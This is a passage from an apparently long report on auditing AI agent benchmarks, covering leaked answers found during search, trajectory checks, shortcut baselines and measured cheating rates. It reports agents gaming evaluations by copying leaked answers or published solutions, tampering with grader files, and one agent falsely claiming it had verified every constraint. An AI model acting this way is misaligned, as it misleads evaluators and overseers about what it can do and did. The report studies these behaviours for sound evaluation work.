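3. Search about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections. Drop every case in which the first entity and the answer appear in the same document under any of their known names.
4. For each model, count only the cases in which it knows both facts separately.
5. Drop cases that the model still gets right when the sentence no longer identifies the first entity, for example when it reads "in the year the person was born".
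6. Drop cases in which the model writes out the intermediate fact or lists several possible answers.

After the search for shared documents, 7,232 cases remained. The table shows how often two of the best models completed the sentence correctly when they knew both facts:

| Bridge entity | Cases in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
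| University | 58 | Too few | Too few |
| City | 33 | Too few | Too few |
| All | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the cases involve facts linked by a year. The same models would have scored far higher on a dataset with more cases linked by a country, though the country results rest on 166 cases at most. When GPT-4o was allowed to write out its reasoning, it succeeded 92.8% of the time, so it could combine the facts but seldom did so without writing out the steps.

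Yang and colleagues also built a comparison set with almost the same mix of relations but no safeguards against shortcuts. The models they compared had an average success rate about three times as high on this set as on the filtered one. Shortcuts probably explain much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. The filter discards cases in which some document mentions the first entity and the answer together, even though a model can still combine the two facts properly in such cases. The remaining cases may also involve more obscure people and places, which could make them harder for other reasons.

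The models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A closed-book success may come from real composition, an association between two names, or a lucky guess. Real composition is a shortcut only if the benchmark claims to test more than combining facts, such as searching for them. Silent composition also matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning.

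### Answers that agents find during the test

Auditors can estimate how exposed a benchmark is to leaked answers before they run an agent. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for the opening words of 513 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and collected the top five snippets for each. The correct answer appeared in the snippets for 25.3% of the questions. Because a short answer can appear by chance or because a page explains the subject, the paper counted a question as contaminated only if the snippets also contained more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This lowered the share to 13.8%.

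An agent can retrieve a leaked answer without benefiting from it. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a paper by researchers at Scale AI, reports that three agents from the search company Perplexity retrieved copies of Humanity's Last Exam from Hugging Face on about 3.4% of its questions. The agents were more accurate on those questions than on the others, but the questions might have been easier. The researchers therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Across three benchmarks, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 points. With about 3% of questions affected, this lowers the overall score by roughly half a point, which matters only when two systems are nearly tied.

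Wang and colleagues looked for leaked answers on exam sites, forums and other sites that republish questions, not just Hugging Face, and tested agents on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied benchmark, their main agent found about 24% of the questions together with their answers. The agent had the right answer in 19% of the steps at which it found a leaked answer, and in 79% of the steps immediately afterwards. These figures exaggerate the effect of finding the answer, because steps at which the agent hadn't yet proposed any answer were counted as wrong.

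Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, most on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They appear to get this figure by comparing the agent's overall accuracy, 24.8%, with its 20.8% on questions where no suspicious links came up. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying them could have added at most two points unless the detector missed some. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the questions. By the same comparison, leaks would appear to have lowered the score on MedMCQA, where the agent did better on the questions without suspicious links. Rerunning the same questions with the leaks blocked avoids comparing different sets of questions.

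A high leakage rate may have little effect on an agent's score. In their test of Gemini Deep Research, the agent visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it hardly needed the leaked answers on these questions.

### Anthropic's review of BrowseComp

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 provides the most useful correction of this kind. Anthropic had run the model on all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, as a single agent and as a team in which one agent delegates research to others. After publishing the scores, Anthropic ran an improved system for detecting unintended solutions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, some runs recovered the benchmark's own answers.

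The improved system flagged 11 questions in the multi-agent run. Anthropic added the sources of the leaks to its blocklist and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight of them correctly, so the score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the best single-agent run, the system flagged three more cases than the original check found. Anthropic marked these as wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

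Although the two corrections changed the scores by the same amount, rerunning the flagged questions gives a better estimate of what the agents can do. Marking a flagged answer as wrong assumes that the agent could not have solved the question without the leak. In the multi-agent run, this would have lowered the score to 85.94%, even though the agents could solve most of the flagged questions without the leaks. Rerunning doesn't rule out memory, however, because a model that learned a leaked answer in training can still give it after the page is blocked.

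The leaks that Anthropic detected on BrowseComp changed the score by less than a point. Memory could matter much more, judging by the closed-book score of Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview is a different model. An auditor with time for only one check on BrowseComp should probably run the closed-book test.

### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies change the facts that a question depends on, and others change what the agent can reach. None of them deals with every problem:

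| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent facts | Memory of the final answer | Memory of older hops, later leaks | Regular replacement |
| Obscure facts | Well-known answers | Models that know more, lucky guesses | Hard to verify, uneven search coverage |
| Invented entities | Memory of the facts | Cues in the text, skipped hops | A separate set of documents |
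| Fixed document collection | Leaks on the live web | Memory, leaks inside the collection | Less realistic searching |
| Blocklist | Known leaks | Unknown copies, memory | Constant updating |

Using recent facts is effective but labor-intensive. For each question in *LiveBrowseComp*, three people independently checked the answer, three checked the difficulty and three checked that it depended on recent information. A fourth person reviewed the results of each check. The questions also expire. The benchmark dates from May 2026, so a model trained on data from later that year may have memorized some of the answers, and scores from different editions will not be directly comparable.

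Obscure facts may stay useful for longer because fewer pages repeat them. But an agent's score then depends more on whether its search engine indexes the right page, and reviewers have a harder time ruling out a second correct answer. Invented entities avoid both problems, but they don't exist on the web, so they can test an agent only inside documents written for the purpose.

A fixed collection of documents lets an auditor delete evidence and give every agent the same search results. Testing with one measures a narrower skill, since the agent doesn't have to handle missing pages or a live search engine's ranking. The collection can also contain the benchmark's source material. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Its searches returned no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA,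 whose questions come from PubMed articles.

Blocklists are the easiest remedy and keep the rest of the web available, but they work only for copies that someone has found. Restricting access to the original dataset has the same weakness. *Search-Time Data Contamination* describes users who downloaded restricted benchmarks and uploaded open copies. Some had removed the canary strings, markers that help developers keep test questions out of training data. Filtering out pages published after the benchmark can remove copies that nobody has found yet, but it depends on accurate publication dates, which many pages lack.

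For an existing web benchmark, it is sensible to combine a blocklist with a review of the pages each agent retrieved and a rerun of any flagged questions. The closed-book test then shows which of the remaining correct answers the model could have given without searching. For a new benchmark presented as a test of discovery, recent and obscure facts are worth the extra cost if there is a budget to keep replacing them.

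## Checking the path a search agent took

A closed-book test shows that a model could have answered from memory, but not whether it did so in a particular run. To find that out, an auditor has to read the trajectory. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) examines runs by Search-R1, an open search agent from 2025, on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. A language model proposed labels for the errors, and people reviewed them.

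The final score counts every run that ends in a correct answer as a success. Of those runs, 80.4% on HotpotQA, 44.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 56.3% on MuSiQue had no faulty step. The MuSiQue figure is based on only about 56 correct answers. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the most common fault in these runs was a claim the agent made without any evidence.

### What to record

An auditor can match hops to pages and queries only if the log contains what the agent actually saw. It should include:

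- every tool call, numbered within its round
- the exact query or page requested
- the text that reached the model, as opposed to everything the search engine returned
- the model's visible reasoning, any failed calls and the final answer

The third item is easy to get wrong because a search tool can return passages that the agent never sees, and those cannot influence it. In an experiment in *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026), the search tool returned 50 passages per query, but the agent saw at most ten of them and never saw the same passage twice.

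The auditor then works through the intended chain, for which *PrimeSeeker* (2026) has a useful checklist. For each step, the auditor finds the log event that supports it and copies out the shortest relevant passage. They grade the evidence as weak if it is only on topic, useful if it makes a better query possible, and decisive if it identifies a needed entity or verifies the answer. They also note what the agent could do next because of that evidence.

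Tracing the queries backwards also helps. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a log into a graph with a node for the question, one for each query and its results, one for the answer, and one for prior knowledge. An arrow between two queries means the later one used something the earlier one found. If part of a query or answer has no visible source, its arrow comes from the prior-knowledge node. A program extracts the queries, and a language model draws most of the arrows. Compared with 100 graphs drawn by people, the arrows had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

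The graph shows whether a clue contributed to the answer or only to a search that the agent abandoned. Sang and colleagues tested how well counting the clues a run used could distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On BrowseComp, counting clues used anywhere in the run scored 0.459, while counting only those on the main path to the answer scored 0.764. An auditor who counts a hop as completed wherever it appears in the log will therefore credit searches that didn't contribute to the answer.

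### When the answer first appears

Deng and colleagues use three simpler measures in FORT. For a successful run τ, they are:

- Ω(τ), the number of retrieval calls, counting each call separately even if the agent makes several in one round.
- T_hit(τ), the first round in which the accepted answer appears in either a retrieved result or the model's visible text. Anything before the first search counts as round 0.
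- I_prior(τ), which is 1 if the model names the answer before any retrieved result does, and 0 otherwise.

In a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 200 questions from OpenSeeker, a public dataset for training search agents, successful runs averaged 50.2 calls. The answer appeared by round 2.5 on average (T_hit), so the high number of calls alone doesn't show that the questions required long chains. In 20.0% of the runs, the model named the answer before it appeared in any retrieved result. Much of the later searching probably went into checking the answer or following other leads. The calls can't simply be split into those before and after the answer, because T_hit counts rounds and a round can contain several calls.

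The results also depend on the solver. With Qwen3.5-397B, the OpenSeeker runs averaged 84.7 calls, the answer appeared at round 9.3 on average, and the model named it before it appeared in 31.9% of runs. The number of calls alone can hide how early the answer appears. The same solver averaged 47.7 calls on DeepDive and 47.8 on DeepResearch-9K, but the answer appeared at round 15.5 on DeepDive and round 3.4 on DeepResearch-9K.

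What a model remembers from training can even make a run longer. *The Library Theorem* (2026) tested a model that had to look things up in an indexed store. When the entries were numbers it couldn't have known, the model used a median of 1,897 tokens and was always right. With familiar encyclopedia content in a store of the same size, it used a median of 100,597 tokens, and 57% of the trials hit the limit. It tended to answer from memory or keep writing instead of reading the pages.

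T_hit also has a weakness, because an answer can appear before anything identifies it as the answer. For example, a year or a country may appear by chance or in a list of twenty candidates. Deng and colleagues found only a modest correlation between T_hit and the length of the most demanding chain of dependent searches before the answer appeared (0.31 on public datasets and 0.36 on FORT).

To check I_prior, three annotators read 200 trajectories without knowing its value. They found that the model had named the answer first in 89 of the 100 trajectories with a value of 1, and in 3 of the 100 with a value of 0. This validates the order of events but doesn't show that the answer came from memory. For example, I_prior is also 1 when the model correctly calculates the number of years between two retrieved dates and no page states that number.

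### A short run, annotated

The original bridge question from the clue audit gave an exact span of 187.4 metres, along with a chain leading from a national library to the bridge's builder. Here is an invented run on that question, with invented names:

| Call | Search | What the result adds | Source of the search terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, first | Architect of the national library | Ivo Maren | Question |
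| Round 1, second | Bridge with a 187.4-metre main span | Velm Bridge, opened in 1934 | Question |
| Round 2 | Velm Bridge, trams, builder | It carries a tram line, and Koss & Sons built it | Round 1, second call |
| Round 3 | Founder of Koss & Sons, education | He studied under Professor Adler | Round 2 |
| Round 4 | Ivo Maren's teacher | Professor Adler | Round 1, first call |

The agent then answers "Velm Bridge". Ω is 5, T_hit is 1 and I_prior is 0. Every link in the intended chain has a supporting page, so an auditor who only checks coverage would give this run full marks.

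The last column shows that the agent found the bridge by its span and then worked back towards the library. This is a thorough alternative route if the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can verify a set of linked facts. But if the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can discover the bridge through the people connected to it, the agent took a shortcut, because it had the answer after one round and used the chain only to confirm it.

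### Hiding each name until the agent reaches the page before it

WebDetective, the benchmark in *Demystifying Deep Search*, makes trajectories easier to interpret by controlling what the agent can find. Its questions contain no hints about the path, and its copy of Wikipedia masks the name of each entity in the chain until the agent visits the previous entity's page. In the question about Kane Cornes's father, for example, the agent shouldn't be able to find the stepmother of Kane's brother without first opening the brother's page.

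The team built each question as follows:

1. Start with a simple question whose answer is a Wikipedia entity. Remove the direct link from the starting page to the answer, then find the shortest other path of links between them.
2. Take the sentence containing each link as a piece of evidence.
3. Ask a strong language model the question with no evidence, with all of it, and with each piece missing in turn. Keep the question only if the model is right with all the evidence and wrong every other time.
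4. Have two researchers check that the chain is logical and necessary, and that the wording gives nothing away.

The researchers reviewed about 450 questions that had passed the automatic checks and kept only 200. Some chains had nothing to do with the question, some had logical gaps, and some questions contained subtle hints. The automatic checks also depend on the knowledge stored in one model, Qwen3-235B, and masking names on a page doesn't remove them from another model's memory.

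WebDetective allows an agent to deviate from the intended chain. For any page the agent skipped, the evaluators test whether the model knows the missing fact, for example by asking it to complete "Kane Cornes has brother". They also give a judge model only the evidence from the pages the agent visited, and accept the route if the judge can answer the question from that evidence.

One question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended chain goes through the single on which the song was a B-side, but an agent could also go through the discography of the band, Belle and Sebastian. This example doesn't fit the masking rule well, because the rule should hide the album's name until the agent opens the single's page.

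A separate search score also gives credit for a correct answer without complete evidence if the agent searched and took no more hops than the intended chain. This rewards efficient use of memory, but a model that already knew the answer could run one perfunctory search and receive the same credit.

### What 25 models did in 2025

The team tested 25 models, allowing each up to 40 tool calls per question. o3-Pro did best, answering 56.0% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 and Grok-4 each scored 50.5%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 44.5%, and the lowest score was 12.5%. With 200 questions, a score near 50% is accurate to within about seven points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

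Many models failed even when they had complete evidence, meaning they had found or could recall every fact in the chain. Qwen3-235B had complete evidence for 72.5% of the questions but answered only 21.5% correctly. GPT-5 had complete evidence for 79.0% of the questions.

The published scores also make it possible to work out how many correct answers came without complete evidence. Let s be the number of questions for which a model had complete evidence, a the number it attempted, and x the number it answered correctly with complete evidence. The benchmark's "knowledge utilisation" score equals 2x/(s + a), and its score for appropriate refusals helps to determine a. Solving for x gives:

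| Model | Correct answers | With complete evidence | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 112 | 83 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 88 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 | 11 | 37 |

o3-Pro has 11 more correct answers than GPT-5 overall, but five fewer with complete evidence. Neither gap is large enough to rank the two models confidently. The result for GPT-OSS-120B is much clearer, since about three quarters of its correct answers came without complete evidence. It may have remembered the final answer without knowing the intermediate facts, guessed, or taken a valid route that the evaluation missed. The search score gives it credit for 15 of these 37 answers.

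### Deleting a page and replaying the run

WebDetective shows which pages an agent visited, but not whether any of them affected what it did next. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues test this by replaying runs. They delete one passage the agent read, keep everything before that point unchanged, and let the agent continue. This shows how the passage affected the rest of the search, which deleting a hop's evidence before the run does not show.

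One question asks for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who passed bills to help with global warming. An early passage gives the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party, so a reader who sees only that passage can't answer the question. But the agent uses her name in its next query and finds the party. Deleting the passage would remove the name the agent needed for that query.

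They compare the original run with the replay in three ways. Δa is the fall in the answer's F1 score, from 0 to 1. Δq is the fall in how well the next query retrieves the supporting passages, also from 0 to 1. Δt is the number of extra turns, which ranged from −2 to 3. They rescale each measure and add them up to get the passage's causal usefulness:

U = (Δa + 1)/2 + (Δq + 1)/2 + (Δt + 2)/5.

A passage whose deletion changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4, or 1.4. A higher score means the passage helped overall. Another measure, static usefulness, is how much a passage improves the answer of a reader who sees only the question and that passage.

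They applied this to 1,000 HotpotQA questions, excluding runs that ended after one turn, and obtained 23,322 observations. The rank correlation between static and causal usefulness was −0.026, or practically zero. The agent may therefore need a passage that looks useless on its own, so an auditor can't identify the necessary pages by testing them one at a time.

However, the static measure barely varied, because only 3.3% of the passages improved the isolated reader's answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues emphasize that 35.7% of the passages were causally useful but statically useless, though they acknowledge that two unrelated measures would produce almost exactly this share. When they replaced static usefulness with search-engine relevance scores, which varied more, the correlation was still only −0.016. That comparison left out the 59% of observations on which the two relevance scores disagreed.

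Chance may be a bigger problem, because a small change to the input can send an agent down a different path for no meaningful reason. On average, deleting a passage slightly improved both the final answer and the next query. The typical deletion changed nothing, while others helped or hurt considerably. Some of these effects are presumably real, but random variation pushes a correlation towards zero, so the near-zero result is only moderate evidence that the two kinds of usefulness are unrelated.

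Mukhopadhyay and colleagues turned off random sampling and kept the hardware the same, but they note that a model's outputs can still vary between runs. An auditor therefore needs repeated runs and matched controls, as in other deletion tests. On the open web, the auditor would also need to save the search results, because a search engine may return different pages the second time.

A further analysis supports the explanation that agents pick up names from useful passages. Names that appeared mainly in relevant passages turned up in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. Some names in the first group may already have been in the question, which would exaggerate the difference. All of these results come from one small agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B and limited to four searches. A stronger agent might recover more easily from losing a passage.

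### Opening a page is not using it

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes retrieval gaps, where an agent never finds the evidence, from utilization gaps, where it finds the evidence but doesn't use it correctly. A list of visited pages can reveal retrieval gaps but not utilization gaps, and it can't show whether a correct answer depended on those pages.

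*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) has 1,011 four-option questions about computer science papers, and its log records whether the agent opened at least one section of every paper containing the answer. GPT-5.3 codex answered 82.5% of the questions correctly. It was right about 90% of the time when it had opened all the necessary papers, but the published figures imply that it was still right about 63% of the time when it had not opened them all.

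The agent could have found enough information in an abstract or in only one of the two necessary papers, remembered the answer, or guessed. It scored 48.6% without any tools, so it would probably have answered many of the same questions correctly without opening the papers. Replaying the run after deleting a paper or changing the relevant fact in it would test this for a particular question.

Park and colleagues also measured chance variation by running three models through the whole benchmark three times with nothing changed. The standard deviation of accuracy was under one point for two of them and 3.1 points for the third, Gemma-4-31B. Results on individual questions can vary much more than overall accuracy does.

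### When the written record misleads

An agent's description of its own work can be false even when its answer is right. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a run in which the agent gave the correct essay title and claimed to have independently verified every constraint, but the log did not support that claim. Many of the language models that judged the run found no errors, apparently because the final answer was correct. An auditor can reduce this bias by having someone assess the trajectory before they learn whether the answer was right.

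The record can also be incomplete. A model may recognize the answer immediately, write nothing about it, and choose queries likely to confirm it. If a page then named the answer before the model did, I_prior would be 0, and the graph might show a proper chain. Sang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect influences that never appear in the log.

Automatic checks of the written steps also make mistakes. Jeon and colleagues' system, GraphRail, extracts facts from the question, the retrieved documents and the reasoning, then labels evidence as missing or unused and claims as unsupported. On Search-R1's HotpotQA runs, one version caught 96.0% of the errors, but about 42% of its error reports were false alarms. GPT-4.1-mini, as a judge, raised fewer false alarms but caught only 56.2% of the errors. GraphRail is therefore better suited to selecting runs for a person to read than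 to grading them.

### Good routes that score badly

Comparing an agent's path with a single intended chain penalizes valid alternatives. Even a more flexible measure can give a low score to a search that is untidy but sound. SearchAtlas scores each run partly on whether its evidence has the shape expected for that type of question. Sang and colleagues reviewed 100 cases in which this score disagreed with the final result: 68 wrong answers with high scores and 32 correct answers with low scores.

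In one of the wrong runs, the agent linked the clues to the singer Bruno Mars without evidence, then kept collecting facts about him in an orderly way, even though some contradicted the question. Among the correct runs with low scores, some agents had relied on memory, but more had searched too much. One found the right answer after a series of nearly identical queries.

A low path score is a reason to read through the agent's run. The auditor can then apply WebDetective's test of whether the evidence the agent visited is enough to answer the question.

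## Checking tasks in which the agent acts

In coding, office work and security exercises, a hop is usually an action. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, includes a task in which an agent must file an expense claim through an old company website. The agent has to read the reimbursement rules, find the right amount among receipts and bank records, and get the employee's details from an earlier report. Those details work like a bridge entity, because the agent can't complete the form without them. Similarly, a coding agent has to find a fault before it can fix it.

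The grader usually checks only the end state, which is what the files, databases or servers contain when the agent stops, and not the agent's steps. This does not penalize agents that take an unusual but valid route. However, it also lets an agent pass after skipping a hop, and some agents can alter the files that the grader relies on.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for trusting a score on such tasks. Task validity means that an agent can complete each task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that an agent passes only if it completed the task. A shortcut breaks task validity, while software tests that miss a faulty repair break outcome validity. Errors that make a capable agent fail also count, such as a website failure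 that makes a task impossible.

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the correct end state is an unchanged database. An agent that only returns empty responses therefore passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. On the airline set, it beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

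When the rules require an agent to refuse a request, the database should stay the same. But an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so a pass is no evidence that the agent can check the rules and refuse when necessary.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. On SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything because the benchmark didn't fully isolate its tests from the agent. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the inputs too little.

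The original OSWorld, by contrast, gave scores that were too low. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web software. For one type of attack, the grader had checked for a sign of the attack but not whether the attack worked, which inflated performance by 32.5 points.

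### Three baselines for tasks with actions

A do-nothing agent is the simplest baseline, and it should score zero. If it doesn't, an auditor should report the real agent's results separately for the tasks that the do-nothing agent fails. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, the do-nothing agent passes 38, and a real agent passes 60. The real agent's overall score doesn't show how many of the other 62 tasks it passed, which could be anywhere from 22 to 60 (35% to 97%).

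Other trivial agents are worth running too. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible, and the agent has to say so to pass them. An agent that calls every task impossible would therefore pass these tasks, although one that does nothing would fail them.

A removed-tool baseline removes only the tool that the claimed ability depends on. To test whether a task requires a graphical interface, for example, the auditor lets the agent type commands but not see the screen or use the mouse. If the agent still succeeds, the task doesn't require the interface. If it fails, the task may require the interface, or the agent may just be confused by an unfamiliar set of tools. As a matched control, the auditor can remove an irrelevant tool instead.

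The auditor can also supply or withhold an intermediate result. In the expense task, the auditor can put the employee's details in the instructions or delete the earlier report. If the agent completes the claim without the report, it found the details elsewhere, guessed them, or benefited from a grader that didn't check them. If supplying the details greatly raises the pass rate, finding them was a real obstacle. Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* include a simulated user who answers questions, so an agent might also recover a withheld fact by asking.

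Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a similar procedure to validate OverclaimBench, in which agents review files that contain planted defects. For each defect, they gave a model only the relevant files and checked that the model reported the defect, stopped reporting it once they removed it, and needed all of those files to identify it.

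### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the original OSWorld, which has 361 tasks on a Linux computer. One reviewer sorted every task, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short Python scripts. One task asks the agent to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would normally do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can write a script instead because the grader checks only the finished spreadsheet.

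These figures don't mean that 45% of the tasks contain a shortcut. Some of those tasks explicitly ask for the command line, and a script is a good way to edit a spreadsheet if the benchmark claims to test general computer use. The script is a shortcut only if people read the score as a measure of skill with a graphical interface.

The leaderboard gives some idea of what agents can do without scripts. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with no separate channel for running code. The best system of any kind scored 90.2%. The two systems differ in other ways, so the gap of about four points doesn't measure the value of that channel. Agents may also write scripts without the channel. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download spreadsheet packages for Python even though its setup included no tool for running code.

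*OSWorld 2.0* mainly evaluates how well agents operate a graphical interface, and its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents still did much of the work without that interface. GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, file operations and APIs. Claude Opus 4.7 used about 37% on these and about the same share on the graphical interface.

Agents therefore still use scripts on the new benchmark, but these shares don't show how many tasks an agent could complete without the screen. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a short profile of the benchmark, gives no estimate comparable to the earlier 45%. Running the tasks without the graphical interface would provide one.

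The screen may matter more than it did before. GPT-5.5 did worse when a task's constraints appeared only in the visible workflow, and it completed 13.0% of the tasks, compared with 18.2% for Opus 4.7. But the breakdown comes from one run per model, and the models differ in more than their use of scripts. Scores have also risen since then. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33%, so newer models may divide their work between scripts and the screen differently.

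*OSWorld 2.0* has a useful way to record shortcuts. For each type of difficulty in a task, such as information that arrives partway through, reviewers label the run "handled", "blocked" or "untested". "Untested" means the agent bypassed the difficulty or failed before reaching it, so an agent that passes the task by avoiding a difficulty gets no credit for overcoming it.

### Whether a shortcut exists and whether an agent used it

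The flaw in SWE-Lancer shows that agents could have scored 100% without doing the work, but it doesn't show that any agent did. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, designed an audit to separate these questions. They say that a benchmark has protocol validity if its rules, tools and grading keep the claimed ability necessary for success. For each run, they ask:

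1. Did the benchmark expose something that could improve the score without the claimed ability?
2. Did the agent use it?
3. Did the resulting score overstate the agent's ability?

An agent might open a file of withheld answers but not use them, in which case its score is still valid. A grader might also give full marks to an empty submission, which makes the score misleading even though the agent exploited nothing. An agent more clearly used a shortcut in an AutoLab benchmark task that required an efficient way to sort numbers. It submitted the best design, which was already public, and got full marks. The log showed no sign that it had searched for a design itself.

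Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They found shortcuts or grading failures that affected the score in 331 of 494 runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science and 24 of 36 (66.7%) on AutoLab. On Frontier Science, the agents mostly found the source paper and copied its solution, much as search agents copy leaked answers. The rate was no higher than 21.7% in any other set of runs, and five sets had no such cases.

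Frontier Science accounts for about three quarters of the cases. Without it, the rate is 100 in 1,891, or about 5%. Neither figure can be used to estimate how common the problem is across benchmarks, because five of the sets contained only runs that already looked suspicious. The Frontier Science figure also covers only runs that passed.

The audit uses a language model, and a program checks the model's verdicts against the run's records. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the audit caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. The reported count may therefore be too low.

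To measure the effect on scores, Shao and colleagues define the Mislead gap,

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. In five cases where they had both scores, the gap ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These were selected cases, so the average effect could be much smaller.

The Frontier Science comparison may also overstate how much finding the source paper raises scores. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403, a gap of 0.447, but agents that found the paper may have been more capable or persistent to begin with. Running the same agents again with the paper blocked would give a better estimate of the effect.

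### Why measured rates of cheating differ

Several groups have measured how often agents cheat on cybersecurity tasks. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's Hamin and Edelman describe cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works. Cheating in this sense includes shortcuts such as looking up a published solution, and it doesn't require intent to deceive.

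CAISI and the security company Dreadnode both used Cybench, a set of challenges from past hacking competitions. An agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable system, or examine its software, to find a secret string called a flag. Many of the solutions are online. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, report Dreadnode's results for 22 models on 23 of these challenges. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers the UK AI Security Institute's own cybersecurity tasks. The table compares the rates that CAISI and Dreadnode measured:

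| Source | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Passes due to cheating | All stored runs | 0.3% |
| CAISI, internal CVE-Bench | Passes due to cheating | All stored runs | 4.8% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 506 runs | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes that involved cheating | 506 runs | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes that involved cheating | 210 passes | 37.1% |

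The two Cybench studies calculate their cheating rates differently, with CAISI's 0.3% being a share of all runs and Dreadnode's 37.1% a share of passes. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes were 15.4% of all its runs, about 50 times CAISI's rate.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the models and their tools. CAISI searched its old records and found four Cybench cases, all from o3 and GPT-5, which were both released in 2025. Kouremetis and colleagues included newer models, gave every agent tools for searching the web, and in this condition didn't tell them to avoid published solutions.

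The two groups also counted cheating differently. CAISI counted a run only if cheating produced the solution, and it describes its rates as lower bounds because its detection tool can miss cases. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass with signs of cheating, even if the cheating didn't help. They also ran a program that flagged every suspicious pattern it could find, then had a language model and, where necessary, a person review the results.

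AISI found that every model it tested attempted to cheat in some runs. It counted attempts whether or not they worked, so its results don't show how much cheating inflated scores. Its detection tool can also miss cases. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

Kouremetis and colleagues report that agents passed 41.5% of their runs but solved only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. They attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating. This probably overstates the effect of cheating, because an agent that looks up a solution might have been able to solve the challenge anyway.

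The paper's own experiment supports this objection. With a severe warning that cheating would lead to automatic failure, cheated passes fell from 78 to 11 and clean solutions rose from 132 to 174, or 34.4% of 506 runs. This puts the inflation in the pass rate closer to 7 percentage points than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges with no warning, 8 of them cleanly, and 20 with a milder instruction against cheating, all of them cleanly.

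Each model attempted each challenge only once per condition, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The warning might also have made some cheating harder to detect. Even so, the share of passes that were clean when agents received no warning is a poor measure of what agents can do legitimately.

### Correct results with missing steps

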